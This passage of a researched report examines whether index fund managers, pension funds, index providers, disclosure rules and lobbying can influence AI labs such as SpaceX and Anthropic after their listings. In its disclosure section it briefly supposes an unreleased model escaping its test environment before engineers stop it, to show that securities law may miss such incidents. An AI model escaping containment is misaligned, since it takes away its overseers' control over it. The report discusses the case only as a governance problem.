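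Most other investors apparently wanted Musk to be paid. On the same day, Tesla's shareholders approved its executive pay in general with 78.2% of the vote. *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025) reports that the figure was 69.2% without insiders' shares, and that the new award would also have passed without those shares. *Tesla’s vote wasn’t about pay* (Goodwin, 2026) argues that shareholders used their own judgment about what would create long-term value. If so, a fund manager that voted yes may have agreed with its clients rather than deferred to Musk.

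Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted against the award. It has one client, the Norwegian state, and no pension business to win from American companies, so Bebchuk and Hirst's theory would predict that it felt freer to oppose Musk. One vote can't confirm the theory, and State Street opposed Musk's pay in 2024 despite having the same commercial motives as its two larger rivals.

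The main problem with applying Vanguard's 2024 reasoning to an AI lab is that Vanguard judged Musk's pay by Tesla's return alone. Suppose a lab's founder increased the lab's value by $150 billion through an early release that cost diversified investors an expected $365 billion across their portfolios. By Vanguard's standard, the founder would have earned a reward. A manager who applied that standard carefully, with no wish to please the founder, could still vote against its clients' interests.

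### The fall in support for environmental and social proposals

Fund managers would probably classify a shareholder proposal about catastrophic AI risk as environmental and social. The Big Three's support for proposals in that category has almost disappeared since 2021.

| Year to June | BlackRock, worldwide | Vanguard, United States | State Street, large American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 40% | – | – |
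| 2022 | 21% | 12% | – |
| 2023 | 7% | 2% | 19% |
| 2024 | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| 2025 | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 2026 | 0.3% | – | – |

BlackRock's figures up to 2025 come from ESG Dive, and its 2026 figure is one proposal out of 318. The 318 include Japan for the first time, and BlackRock counts abstentions as support. Vanguard's figures come from ESG Dive and The Standard's *Vanguard joins BlackRock cuts support for shareholder items on climate social issues*, and State Street's come from Stewart. The columns cover different companies, so the trend within each is more reliable than a comparison between them.

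The managers say they vote against proposals because of flaws in the proposals themselves. Vanguard said in 2023 that the number of proposals had risen from 290 to 359 in a year, and that better disclosure by companies had made many of them unnecessary. BlackRock's usual objections are that a proposal has no economic merit, is too prescriptive, or asks for something the company already does.

There is some truth in this. Campaigners who oppose environmental and social policies now file a third of the proposals in this category, and their proposals won only 1.2% support on average in 2026, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026). Support for the other proposals rose slightly, from 16.8% to 18%.

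But weak proposals can't explain the whole fall. *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Stewart, 2025) looked only at proposals that won at least 30% of the votes of shareholders independent of the company. Six large American managers, including the Big Three, supported 46% of these in 2021 and 18% in 2025. Six large European managers supported 91% in 2025, about the same as in earlier years.

The comparison is flawed because whether a proposal is in the sample depends partly on the votes being studied. When the largest American managers withdrew their support, many proposals fell below 30% support and dropped out. The sample shrank from more than 100 proposals a year to 30 in 2025. Even so, American and European managers voted on the same proposals at the same companies, and both owed a duty to their clients. European clients may want different things from American clients, but their financial interests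 seem unlikely to differ this much.

Politics probably explains part of the gap. Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, thinks that American political and regulatory actions in 2025 discouraged some managers from supporting social proposals. Those actions can't be the full explanation either, since BlackRock and Vanguard had made most of their cuts by 2023. But American politicians were already attacking managers over climate policy by then, so the timing is compatible with the fear of backlash that Bebchuk and Hirst describe.

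Companies' political spending is a partial exception. Harvard Magazine reported that Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, accused the largest managers of "total deference to management" on this subject. The Big Three's support for proposals on politics at large American companies has since risen, from 4.5% in 2023 to 15.6% in 2025, while their support for other social proposals fell. They seem more comfortable with subjects that resemble ordinary corporate governance.

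### What to expect at SpaceX and Anthropic

The Big Three will most likely support nearly all of both companies' directors, occasionally oppose one over independence or pay, and reject most proposals about AI. They may support proposals for equal voting rights, which would have little chance of passing.

If outside shareholders at SpaceX voted as Meta's did on AI data, a similar proposal would get about 6% of the total vote, because Musk holds about 82% of the votes. At Anthropic it would get at most about 14%. A proposal for equal voting rights with 85% outside support would get about 15% at SpaceX and up to 37% at Anthropic. The defeats would look very different in size, even though outside support was the same at both companies.

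Campaigners would therefore probably win more support from large fund managers with a proposal about governance than with one about catastrophe. For example, they could ask a lab to let independent directors see safety test results before a release, which managers could support as ordinary board oversight. But at SpaceX, they would first have to satisfy the restrictions on filing a proposal.

Past votes could be a poor guide to future ones. The AI proposals so far have mostly concerned data, bias and privacy, so votes on them reveal little about how managers would vote after a lab's model caused a serious accident. The share of environmental and social proposals that BlackRock supported fell from over 40% to 7% in two years, and a shock could raise it as quickly. Vanguard's two new voting teams have short records, and *2026 Vanguard Policy Updates* (Chang, 2026) reports that their policies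 give them more flexibility in holding directors accountable.

Deference could also make a lab safer. If an impatient hedge fund proposed a resolution against a long delay at Anthropic, index fund managers that habitually side with the board would help defeat it. But deference, like founders' voting control, also protects reckless leaders.

The first good evidence will probably come from the two companies' annual meetings in 2027. American funds must publish by the end of each August how they voted in the 12 months to June 30. If a meeting is in the spring, savers will be able to look up their fund's vote within a few months. If it is in July or later, they may have to wait until August 2028.

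## Effect: whether index fund ownership has changed what companies do

The seventh premise is that the labs will change what they do because of their new shareholders. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so the best evidence comes from companies that index funds have owned for decades. Index funds seem to have changed some things that outsiders can easily count, such as the number of women on boards. Economists disagree about whether the funds have improved how companies are run, and no study has tested whether they prevent disasters.

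### Why cause is hard to establish

If companies in which index funds own 15% behave differently from companies in which they own 5%, the funds may not be the cause. Index funds own more of a company when it belongs to popular indexes and has a large float. Such companies also tend to be bigger and to get more attention from journalists and regulators, which could improve their conduct regardless of what the funds do.

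Founders cause a similar problem. Suppose companies with a dominant founder have fewer independent directors and also small floats, so index funds own little of them. Companies with more index ownership would then tend to have more independent boards, even if no fund manager had ever cast a vote.

### The border between two indexes

Researchers therefore look for similar companies whose index ownership differs for an arbitrary reason. Until 2007, Russell ranked American companies by market value at the end of each May and put the largest 1,000 in the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 in the Russell 2000. The companies ranked 1,000th and 1,001st were almost the same size, but the Russell 2000 had much more index money relative to the value of its companies.

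*Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) estimates that in 2004, funds tracking the Russell 2000 held $38.9 billion of shares in companies worth $1,237 billion, or about 3.1% of each company. Funds tracking the Russell 1000 held $84.9 billion of shares in companies worth $12,002 billion, or about 0.7%. Index funds would therefore be expected to own about 2.4 percentage points more of a company that slipped from 1,000th to 1,001st place, even though its business had hardly changed. The actual difference that year was 2.1 points. If companies just below the border then behaved differently from those just above it, the index funds would be a plausible cause.

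Researchers have difficulty identifying which companies were close to the border because Russell generally does not publish its May values. Many used Russell's June weights instead, but those depend on float. By June weight, the companies at the bottom of the Russell 1000 are often ones whose insiders hold many of the shares, while those at the top of the Russell 2000 are mostly widely held, so researchers who compared the two groups were comparing different kinds of company.

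Wei and Young (2024), in *Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?*, exposed the problem by checking who owned the companies in March, three months before Russell updated its indexes. The gap in ownership by large institutions already existed then, so the update could not have caused it.

In *Identification Using Russell 1000/2000 Index Assignments* (2024), Appel, Gormley and Keim agree that this mistake spoiled several studies, but argue that their own method avoids it by controlling for both size in May and float. They also point out that Wei and Young looked at all institutions, whose total holdings don't change at the border, although index funds' holdings do. This seems a good defense of the 2016 study, though that study's main test still uses an approximation of Russell's May values.

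Since 2007, Russell has kept companies near the border in their old index. A company in the Russell 2000 usually has to climb to about 800th place before it moves up, and one in the Russell 1000 has to fall to about 1,200th before it moves down. Newer studies compare companies that just crossed one of these limits with companies that just missed it.

### Three studies that disagree

Appel and colleagues studied about 250 companies on each side of the border from 1998 to 2006. When index funds' ownership was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance between a company and the average), the proportion of independent directors was about 0.7 standard deviations higher. Companies were also more likely to drop a poison pill, a takeover defense that lets other shareholders buy cheap new shares if a bidder acquires too many. On average, 4% of companies dropped one each year, and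 the higher index ownership added 3.5 percentage points to that rate. They found little effect on executive pay, and none on how much companies borrowed or invested.

One of its results is too large to take literally. By its estimate, the same rise in index ownership made companies about one standard deviation less likely to have shares with unequal votes. Only 13% of the companies had such shares, so a standard deviation is about 34 percentage points (the square root of 0.13 × 0.87), and an average likelihood of 13% can't fall by 34 points. The direction of the effect may still be right.

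*Do exogenous changes in passive institutional ownership affect corporate governance* (Schmidt and Fahlenbrach, 2017) found much worse effects in data from 1993 to 2010. When index changes gave a company more passive owners, its chief executive became more likely to also become chairman or president, and the company appointed fewer new independent directors. Investors also reacted worse to its acquisitions, which suggests that executives were buying companies for their own benefit.

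Appel and colleagues think that study's method is biased, because a company that switches indexes has usually just grown or shrunk relative to others. Whatever changed its size could also have changed how its leaders behaved.

The third study, *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2022), compared how index funds and active funds voted on the same proposals between 2004 and 2018. Both kinds of fund voted alike when the proxy adviser ISS agreed with management, but when ISS disagreed, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely to side with management, according to a 2020 draft by Heath and colleagues. This finding doesn't depend on the Russell border, so the dispute over methods doesn't affect it. But ISS can be wrong, so siding with management more often doesn't necessarily mean voting worse.

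They also studied companies near Russell's newer limits. Moving down to the Russell 2000 raised index funds' ownership of a company by about 1.3 percentage points. Top executives' pay then became 43% less sensitive to the share price, while total pay rose by 56%, mainly through higher salaries and bonuses. These effects also seem suspiciously large for such a small change in ownership.

| Study | Years | What went with more index fund ownership |
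|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | 1998–2006 | More independent directors, fewer takeover defenses, fewer companies with unequal votes |
| Schmidt and Fahlenbrach | 1993–2010 | More powerful chief executives, fewer new independent directors, worse acquisitions |
| Heath and colleagues | 2004–2018 | Less independent boards, pay less tied to performance, no improvement in takeover defenses or voting rights |

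### What could reconcile them

Schmidt and Fahlenbrach suggest that index funds are good at oversight that takes little work and bad at oversight that takes a lot. A manager can oppose every poison pill with one sentence in its voting policy, but to judge an acquisition it has to study the target and the price, often before any shareholder meeting. This pattern fits the incentives that fund managers' fees create. It can't be the whole explanation, because Heath and colleagues found no improvement even in poison pills.

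Index funds may also have replaced different shareholders in different studies. Heath and colleagues found that active funds sold about as much as index funds bought. Appel and colleagues found no change in active funds' holdings, so the shares may have come from owners who paid less attention. Index funds could oversee companies less well than active funds but better than some of the other owners they replace. At the labs, index funds will mostly replace employees and venture funds after the lock-ups end, and none of these studies examined that change in ownership.

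The labs are also far larger than any company near the border. Companies in Heath and colleagues' border sample were worth $2.5 billion on average, while Anthropic was worth nearly 900 times that in early December. Fund managers would give a lab much more attention, but a lab would also find it easier to ignore them.

### Carbon emissions

Evidence on carbon emissions is more relevant to AI, because emissions harm the whole economy and not just the company's own shareholders. *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) found that the Big Three concentrated their meetings on large, high-emitting companies in which they had big stakes. Companies in which the Big Three owned more later emitted less.

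The 2020 draft by Azar and colleagues used 42,193 yearly observations of companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018. Among the large companies in the MSCI World index, a rise of about two percentage points in the Big Three's combined stake was associated with a fall of about 2% in emissions. The relationship appeared only once the stake passed 3% to 4%, and it grew stronger in later years, as the Big Three made more public promises about the climate. Azar and colleagues found no such fall among smaller companies.

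A 2% cut is useful but modest. A study for the United Nations, which the paper cites, called for cuts of around 5% every year. The 2% cut also comes from a single rise in ownership, so it wouldn't repeat each year unless the stake kept growing.

Among companies near the border between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 indexes, one extra percentage point of Big Three ownership was associated with about 7% lower emissions. Azar and colleagues caution against applying that figure to all companies, and say their evidence as a whole is not enough to prove that the Big Three caused the cuts. The emissions data are also imperfect, because the data provider used a model to estimate emissions for companies that didn't publish them. In addition, a company can lower its own total by selling a power station to someone who keeps running it, which doesn't reduce overall emissions.

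In 2017, BlackRock voted against two ExxonMobil directors because the company barred directors from discussing climate change with shareholders. Exxon then reconsidered its opposition to disclosing climate risks and let its directors meet shareholders. BlackRock got a meeting and the prospect of more information, neither of which would have reduced emissions directly. Outside shareholders could hope to get about the same from an AI lab.

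### Women on boards

The best evidence that the Big Three can change companies comes from their campaigns for more women directors. State Street began in March 2017 by putting a bronze statue of a girl on Wall Street and threatening to vote against directors at companies that made no progress. Vanguard announced its own campaign that August, and in February 2018 BlackRock added to its voting guidelines that it expected every board to have at least two women.

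Companies had largely ignored earlier appeals, but this time the managers carried out their threat, according to figures in *The Big Three and board gender diversity* by Gormley, Gupta and colleagues (2023) and in their 2022 draft.

| Manager | Directors it targeted | Opposed before the campaign | Opposed during the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Street | Heads of nominating committees at companies with no women directors | About 20% | Nearly 70% in 2017 |
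| BlackRock | Nominating committee members at companies with fewer than two women directors | About 7% | Nearly 30% in 2019 |
| Vanguard | All directors at companies with no women directors | About 9% | 18% in 2019 |

Women held 13.1% of board seats at American public companies in 2016 and 19.7% in 2019. Gormley and colleagues attribute between a third and two thirds of that increase to the campaigns. Companies in which the Big Three owned 8.6 percentage points more of the shares added about 0.10 more women to their boards each year, compared with an average increase of 0.13. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate fell to about 0.045 when Gormley and colleagues allowed for larger companies changing faster than smaller ones.

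The timing makes a coincidence unlikely. Companies began appointing more women in April 2017, six months before the Me Too movement took off. State Street's stake in a company predicted more women directors in 2017, while BlackRock's predicted them only from 2018. Companies that a fund manager had singled out also changed more. The results held when Gormley and colleagues allowed for a quota that California adopted in 2018.

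Hardly any of these directors faced a rival candidate, so votes against them rarely removed them from the board. But those whom a Big Three manager opposed in 2017 or 2018 went from an average of 1.51 board seats in 2016 to 1.32 in 2019, a larger fall than among other directors. Some may have lost seats for other reasons. Still, a director who hopes to join other boards has a reason to avoid public opposition, even when she is certain to be re-elected.

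### What became of the two campaigns

By 2026, the managers had retreated from pressing companies on both emissions and board diversity. BlackRock had almost stopped supporting environmental and social proposals, and the coal lawsuit had made joint pressure on emissions legally risky. In early 2025, all three managers also reduced the board diversity expectations in their American voting policies, as the Trump administration turned against diversity programs.

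The retreat probably matters less for board seats than a similar retreat would for AI safety. Directors usually serve for several years, so many of the women companies appointed in 2018 would have stayed after the pressure ended. A lab decides how carefully to test each new model, so it could return to its old habits at the next release.

### Asking a lab to publish outside safety evaluations

Both campaigns suggest that stewardship works best when the result is visible, the demand is simple, directors have reason to fear a vote, and politicians aren't hostile. Fund managers could ask each lab to publish an outside evaluator's safety findings at least two weeks before releasing a new frontier model.

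Anyone could check whether the lab had published the findings on time. But a published evaluation is useful only if it reveals a danger or makes the lab more careful. That would be harder to judge, because a lab could choose a friendly evaluator or allow too little time for the tests. State Street had less of this problem because it asked for women on boards and counted them.

The demand is also simple enough to fit in a voting policy, and a manager could make it without understanding the tests. But it would cover only a few companies, so managers couldn't spread the cost of developing it across thousands of boards. It could also cost a lab far more than appointing a new director. If a rival was about to release a similar model, the lab could lose customers by waiting two weeks.

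The comparison doesn't hold for votes against directors, because Elon Musk can re-elect every SpaceX director alone, and Anthropic's founders and trust choose its board. Such votes could still hurt a director's reputation, which might worry an independent director at Anthropic who sits on other boards, but would worry a close associate of Musk much less. The SEC's 2025 guidance would also make it legally riskier for a manager that owned more than 5% of a lab to make State Street's threat to that lab specifically.

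The Big Three also do not own enough of the labs yet. They hold roughly 0.6% of SpaceX, and the link with lower emissions appeared only at stakes above 3% to 4%. If they owned a quarter of the float, they would reach that level once the float was 12% to 16% of the company. If the board study's estimate held at a stake of 0.6%, the Big Three's ownership would add one woman to SpaceX's board about every 140 years. That figure excludes any influence the campaign had on companies generally, for example by persuading ISS to adopt a similar policy in 2018.

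Political support is the hardest condition to predict. State Street had it in 2017 when it pushed for more women on boards, because officials and public pension funds had been asking for this for years. Managers that have since faced lawsuits and investigations over climate policy will probably hesitate to lead a new campaign. A serious AI accident could change that within weeks, but their demands would come too late to prevent that accident.

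A request for outside evaluations is still one of the better ones fund managers could make, because they can easily check whether a lab has complied and can leave the technical work to experts. The labs might agree if they already wanted to look responsible, but judging by the evidence from other companies, a lab that strongly objected could refuse.

### What the studies cannot show about rare disasters

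Researchers could measure the campaigns' effects because companies appoint directors and emit carbon every year, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once or never. Suppose each of three labs has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and stewardship halves that chance. The chance of no disaster over ten years would be 74% without stewardship and 86% with it, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that shareholders had helped.

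Researchers would have to count something more common than catastrophes, such as published evaluations, delayed releases or minor accidents. Even if labs with more index fund ownership had fewer minor accidents, they might not be less likely to cause a catastrophe. A lab could get better at stopping its chatbot from giving bad medical advice while remaining just as careless about protecting its most powerful model from theft.

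There is also little evidence on companies controlled by their founders. When Gormley and colleagues looked only at companies with more than one class of shares, the estimated effect of Big Three ownership was half as large and not statistically significant. These companies made up only 6.7% of the sample, so the true effect for them could be anything from zero to about the same as for other companies. Many dual-class companies also give their founders less power than Musk has at SpaceX.

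The studies also measure average effects, which can mislead when a single company could do most of the harm. If shareholders persuade half of all companies to cut emissions by 4%, the effect on the climate is about the same as if every company had cut them by 2%. But if shareholders make two AI labs more careful and a third ignores them, the third could still cause a disaster. The lab that ignores them is likely to be one whose founder can win shareholder votes without their support.

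## Pension funds, courts and regulators: ways around the fund managers

Universal owners can act without waiting for BlackRock or Vanguard to win a vote. A pension fund can write to a lab directly, take back its votes from its fund managers, refuse to buy the shares, sue over false statements or ask governments for safety rules. Safety rules look the most promising, because they would bind even a founder who controls every vote. But pension funds could ask for them long before any lab listed.

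### Letters from pension funds

On May 13, 2026, a month before SpaceX listed, the officials responsible for the pension funds of New York State, New York City and California's public employees wrote to Elon Musk and two other executives. Their funds have more than $1 trillion. *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) argues that index funds will make SpaceX "an unavoidable holding", so its governance should meet basic standards. The officials asked SpaceX to:

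- give every share one vote, or end the extra votes within seven years
- let others remove Musk as chief executive or chairman without his consent
- appoint a mostly independent board and separate the two jobs
- drop mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims
- drop the 3% stake that Texas law lets it require for derivative suits
- let independent directors and outside shareholders approve large deals with Musk's other companies.

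None of these demands concerns AI safety. The letter mentions xAI only as a business that SpaceX had bought and as one of several companies competing for Musk's attention.

SpaceX did not respond to questions about the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, was still asking for a meeting when a Danish fund blacklisted the company at the end of May, according to *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer. The magazine's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk* reports that the council, an association of asset owners, sent a similar letter with 16 of its members in the week of the IPO. SpaceX kept its ten-vote shares, mandatory arbitration and 3% threshold when it listed, and Musk is still both chairman and chief executive.

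SpaceX sold about $75 billion of shares without better governance, although the timing should have favored the pension funds. A company about to sell shares needs buyers and can still rewrite its charter, and the council argued that better governance might raise the share price. The officials also had no pension business to win from SpaceX, so they were free of the commercial motives that make fund managers timid.

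Norway's sovereign wealth fund has $2.3 trillion but has been quieter about SpaceX. It bought shares in the IPO and held 0.05% of the company at the end of June, according to Fouche's *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights*. The fund owns 1.5% of the average listed company. The gap is mostly due to SpaceX's small float, since 1.5% of a 4.24% float is 0.06% of the company. The fund's officials declined to discuss SpaceX's governance, but said they were raising the issue of unequal voting rights in general with stock exchanges, regulators and companies.

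The Norwegian fund has taken a position on how a technology company's products affect people. ThePrint reported that it backed a human rights review at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police, although it had only 0.89% of the votes. It could presumably also back a proposal on safety testing at Anthropic.

At Anthropic, the objections came from SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds. On November 10, it urged prospective investors to be cautious and asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the IPO. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that other investors were worried about the company's business model and finances. The IPO went ahead nine days after SOC's letter and broke the record.

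Investors have had a little more success in starting conversations. Since 2024, a coalition of 64 investors with $8.7 trillion has been writing to 80 technology companies about ethical AI. PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, reported that 37 of the companies, fewer than half, had replied and that 26 were in active discussions.

A listing makes such letters easier to write, because outsiders can see in the prospectus what to object to. But large pension funds could already deal with a private lab by investing in it directly. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, for example, backed SpaceX before the IPO. An investor negotiating a private deal can ask for contractual rights, which a buyer on the stock exchange can't do.

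### Returning votes to savers

The Big Three also let some clients choose how to cast their part of a fund's votes. BlackRock began offering this to institutions in 2022, and Vanguard began a trial for individual savers in 2023. A saver picks a voting policy from a short list, such as one that often supports environmental and social proposals or one that follows the recommendations of each company's board, and the manager divides the fund's votes to match.

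Suppose a fund has 5% of the votes at a lab, and savers with a fifth of its money choose a voting policy that favors safety proposals. The fund then casts 1% of the lab's votes for such a proposal, and its manager decides how to cast the other 4%.

By early 2024, clients with roughly $600 billion had joined BlackRock's program, about a quarter of the eligible money. The total has probably grown since, but it can't be more than about $1.9 trillion, because BlackRock's index team still votes about three quarters of $7.7 trillion in shares under its standard policies.

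Letting index fund savers choose a voting policy is possible only once a lab is listed, since they had no votes while it was private. It also keeps the fund manager's fear of offending executives from affecting those votes. But most savers never choose a policy, and those who do can't write their own instructions on AI. Some will pick the policy that follows the board, so returning votes to savers could even help founders. A large pension fund can usually do more by keeping its votes and writing its own policy.

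### Refusing to buy

An index fund has to hold a lab for as long as the index does. A pension fund can choose a different index, or pay a manager to track a version of the index that leaves the lab out.

AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with $25 billion, excluded SpaceX in May 2026. The ban covers its outside managers, according to *Chief Investment Officer*, and index products that contain SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX*. Reuters' *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation* (2026) reported that the fund could not justify valuing the company above $1 trillion. The fund's investment chief, Anders Schelde, also called the governance "catastrophic" and said that alone would have been enough to exclude SpaceX. He accepted that the fund's returns might differ from the market's for a while.

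In theory, refusing to buy makes it more expensive for a lab to raise money. If a fraction *q* of the world's investment money stays away, everybody else has to hold 1 / (1 − *q*) times as much of the lab as before. They will want a higher return for putting so many eggs in one basket. In a standard model of how investors weigh risk against return, the extra return they demand is

γ × σ² × *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

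Here *w* is the lab's share of the whole market, γ (gamma) measures how much investors dislike risk, and σ (sigma) measures how much the lab's share price moves for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market.

The table uses γ = 3, σ = 40% a year and *w* = 2.2%, which is Anthropic's share of a $100 trillion market at its early December value. The calculation of the fall in the share price assumes that investors' required return was originally 5 percentage points above expected profit growth.

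| Who refuses to buy | Share of the world's money | Extra return demanded (percentage points) | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AkademikerPension alone | 0.025% | 0.0003 | 0.005% |
| The American funds that wrote to SpaceX | 1% | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| A tenth of all investors | 10% | 0.12 | 2.3% |
| Half of all investors | 50% | 1.1 | 17% |

If investors holding a tenth of the world's money had boycotted Anthropic's IPO, the company would have raised about $1.9 billion less than the $81.3 billion it did. That is a small sum to give up to avoid the boycotters' demands. A boycott might hurt more if it also persuaded customers or staff that something was wrong. Even then, a universal owner that refused to buy shares would still suffer from any disaster the company caused.

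Investors' reluctance could even make a lab less safe. If they pay less for OpenAI's shares because they dislike the foundation's control, they could help to weaken that control. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable value, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to loosen the October 2025 agreement that protects its mission.

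The listing probably makes a pension fund's refusal to invest less effective. A private lab raises money from a limited number of large investors, so it notices when one of them declines. Once listed, it can sell shares to millions of investors, including index funds that must buy them regardless of what the pension funds think.

### Conditions on entering an index

Index providers, unlike fund managers, can set conditions that a company must meet before any index fund buys its shares. S&P did this for voting rights in July 2017, a few months after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public. It stopped admitting companies with more than one class of shares to the S&P 500, but let companies already in the index, such as Alphabet and Facebook, stay.

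S&P dropped the rule in April 2023. Airbnb, which had listed in 2020 with unequal votes, joined the S&P 500 that September without giving them up. So at least one large company had stayed out rather than change its share structure. If the rule were still in force, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could join the index with its present structure.

FTSE Russell's rule that at least 5% of a company's votes must be in public hands also dates from 2017, and it still applies. SpaceX's float has at most about 1.3% of the votes. To reach 5%, the float would have to grow to at least 16% of the company. SpaceX has 12 months to comply. Early investors' shares could raise the float enough once their lock-ups end, so Musk may not have to give up anything.

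In principle, an index provider could also require a lab to publish outside safety evaluations before adding it to an index. Founders who wanted index funds' money would then have to comply, even if they controlled the shareholder vote. But a provider earns fees from funds that track its indexes, and those funds want to own the largest companies. A provider that excluded a trillion-dollar lab would risk losing business to one that admitted it. In 2026, the providers mostly loosened their entry rules instead.

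Pension funds have some influence over index providers, because they choose which indexes to follow and can respond to the providers' consultations. This route depends on the lab being listed, and it works best before the lab enters the index, because removing it later would force all the funds that track the index to sell their shares at once.

### What a listed lab has to reveal

Listing gives investors information whether or not they have useful votes. A company selling shares to the American public must publish its accounts, describe the main risks to its business, and report regularly afterward. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely be material.

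*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Before the filing was published, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the company would also name public hostility toward AI as a key risk.

The filing seems less informative about safety. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that it identifies who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether they would keep this power if the company missed a revenue target. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. If careful readers can't agree on who has the final say over a dangerous model, investors can't know whether the arrangement works.

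The main difficulty is that securities law protects people who buy shares, so it covers dangers to the public only when they affect the share price. Suppose an unreleased model escapes its test environment and engineers stop it within an hour. The incident might alarm safety researchers but make no difference to next year's profit. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations complained to the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents. A listed lab would have to report only some of them.

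State laws address the danger more directly. California requires major developers to explain how they would reduce catastrophic risks (The Star, *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, was written to require safety reports for powerful frontier models (New York Law Journal, 2025). If the changes the governor proposed (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025) survived, the final version closely followed California's law. These laws apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors benefit from them whether or not a lab has listed.

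### Punishing a lab that hides a danger

If a lab lies to investors about safety and its shares fall when the truth comes out, people who bought in the meantime can sue for their losses. Suppose Anthropic said that a model had passed every outside test when it had failed one, and the shares later fell by 10%. With a float worth $119 billion, public shareholders would lose at most about $12 billion. The claims would be smaller, because people who bought before the false statement couldn't sue over it.

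The law punishes false statements much more readily than silence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a company's silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to say as little as possible about its tests. Investors would like labs to say more, but the threat of lawsuits could make voluntary safety disclosure worse.

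These lawsuits also do little for a universal owner. The company pays the damages, so the money comes from its current shareholders, and a pension fund may be both paying and receiving them. If a fund owned 1% of the company and suffered 1% of the losses, it would in effect pay its own damages and lose its share of the lawyers' fees. The main benefit would be deterrence, or documents that reveal what the lab knew.

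Mandatory arbitration at SpaceX removes much of that benefit, because the evidence may never become public. SpaceX's shareholders have given up the right to bring a class action like the one in which a jury found Musk liable in March 2026 for defrauding Twitter's shareholders. He is trying to overturn that verdict.

Arbitration doesn't bind the SEC, which has sometimes forced changes that shareholders could not. In 2018, Tesla's shareholders declined to replace Musk as chairman. That same year, the SEC accused him of misleading investors with a tweet about taking Tesla private. In the settlement, he and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he had to give up the chairmanship for at least three years.

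A regulator willing to do that could severely penalize a founder who lied about AI safety. But penalties can also be trivial. The SEC later alleged that Musk had underpaid Twitter's shareholders by at least $150 million by disclosing his stake late, and in May 2026 his trust agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 million (as Levine and colleagues note in their letter), at most 1% of the alleged loss.

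Listing therefore strengthens this existing route. American law already prohibited fraud when private companies sold shares, but a listed company makes far more public statements, and far more people can lose money if those statements are misleading.

### Asking governments to bind every lab

Lobbying for safety rules avoids several of the problems that weaken stewardship. A law can bind Musk, Anthropic's founders and labs that never list. It can also slow competitors down together, which fund managers can hardly ask companies to do without antitrust trouble. American antitrust law generally protects people who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

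Lobbying can also pay for itself. Suppose a disaster would halve the value of a $100 trillion market, and a law would reduce the chance of it by 0.01 percentage points. The expected saving would be $5 billion. Pension funds with $1 trillion in that market would get about $50 million of it, less their share of what the law cost companies. If lobbying had a one in ten chance of deciding whether the law passed, it would be worth spending up to $5 million. A fund manager with the same $1 trillion and a 0.05% fee would earn only about $25,000 a year more if the law passed, so pension funds have much more reason to pay for the lobbying.

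Investors have already lobbied for AI rules. In February 2023, 149 investors with more than $1.66 trillion asked the European Union to strengthen its proposed AI Act, according to Storebrand Asset Management's *Investor Statement in support of digital rights regulations* (2023). The statement itself, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023), is mainly about protecting people's rights when companies and governments use AI, which is a different aim from preventing an accident at a frontier lab.

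It is hard to tell how much such statements achieve, because many other groups lobby on the same laws. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights organized a similar effort on the EU's Digital Services Act in 2022, with 65 investors managing more than $8.7 trillion. It claims only "a modicum of success" in protecting vulnerable groups in the final law, though it has an incentive to claim more.

Other investors have lobbied in the opposite direction. New York venture capitalists warned in a letter that the RAISE Act could hurt innovation (*New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, Empire Report, 2025). They own shares in young AI companies, and one would expect undiversified owners to object.

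When fund managers lobby on AI, they may be thinking of their own costs and not of their clients' portfolios, because they use AI in their own business and have to comply with laws about it. EFAMA, their European association, welcomed a proposal to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems because companies needed more time to prepare. Those rules mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so supporting the delay doesn't imply opposition to rules for frontier labs.

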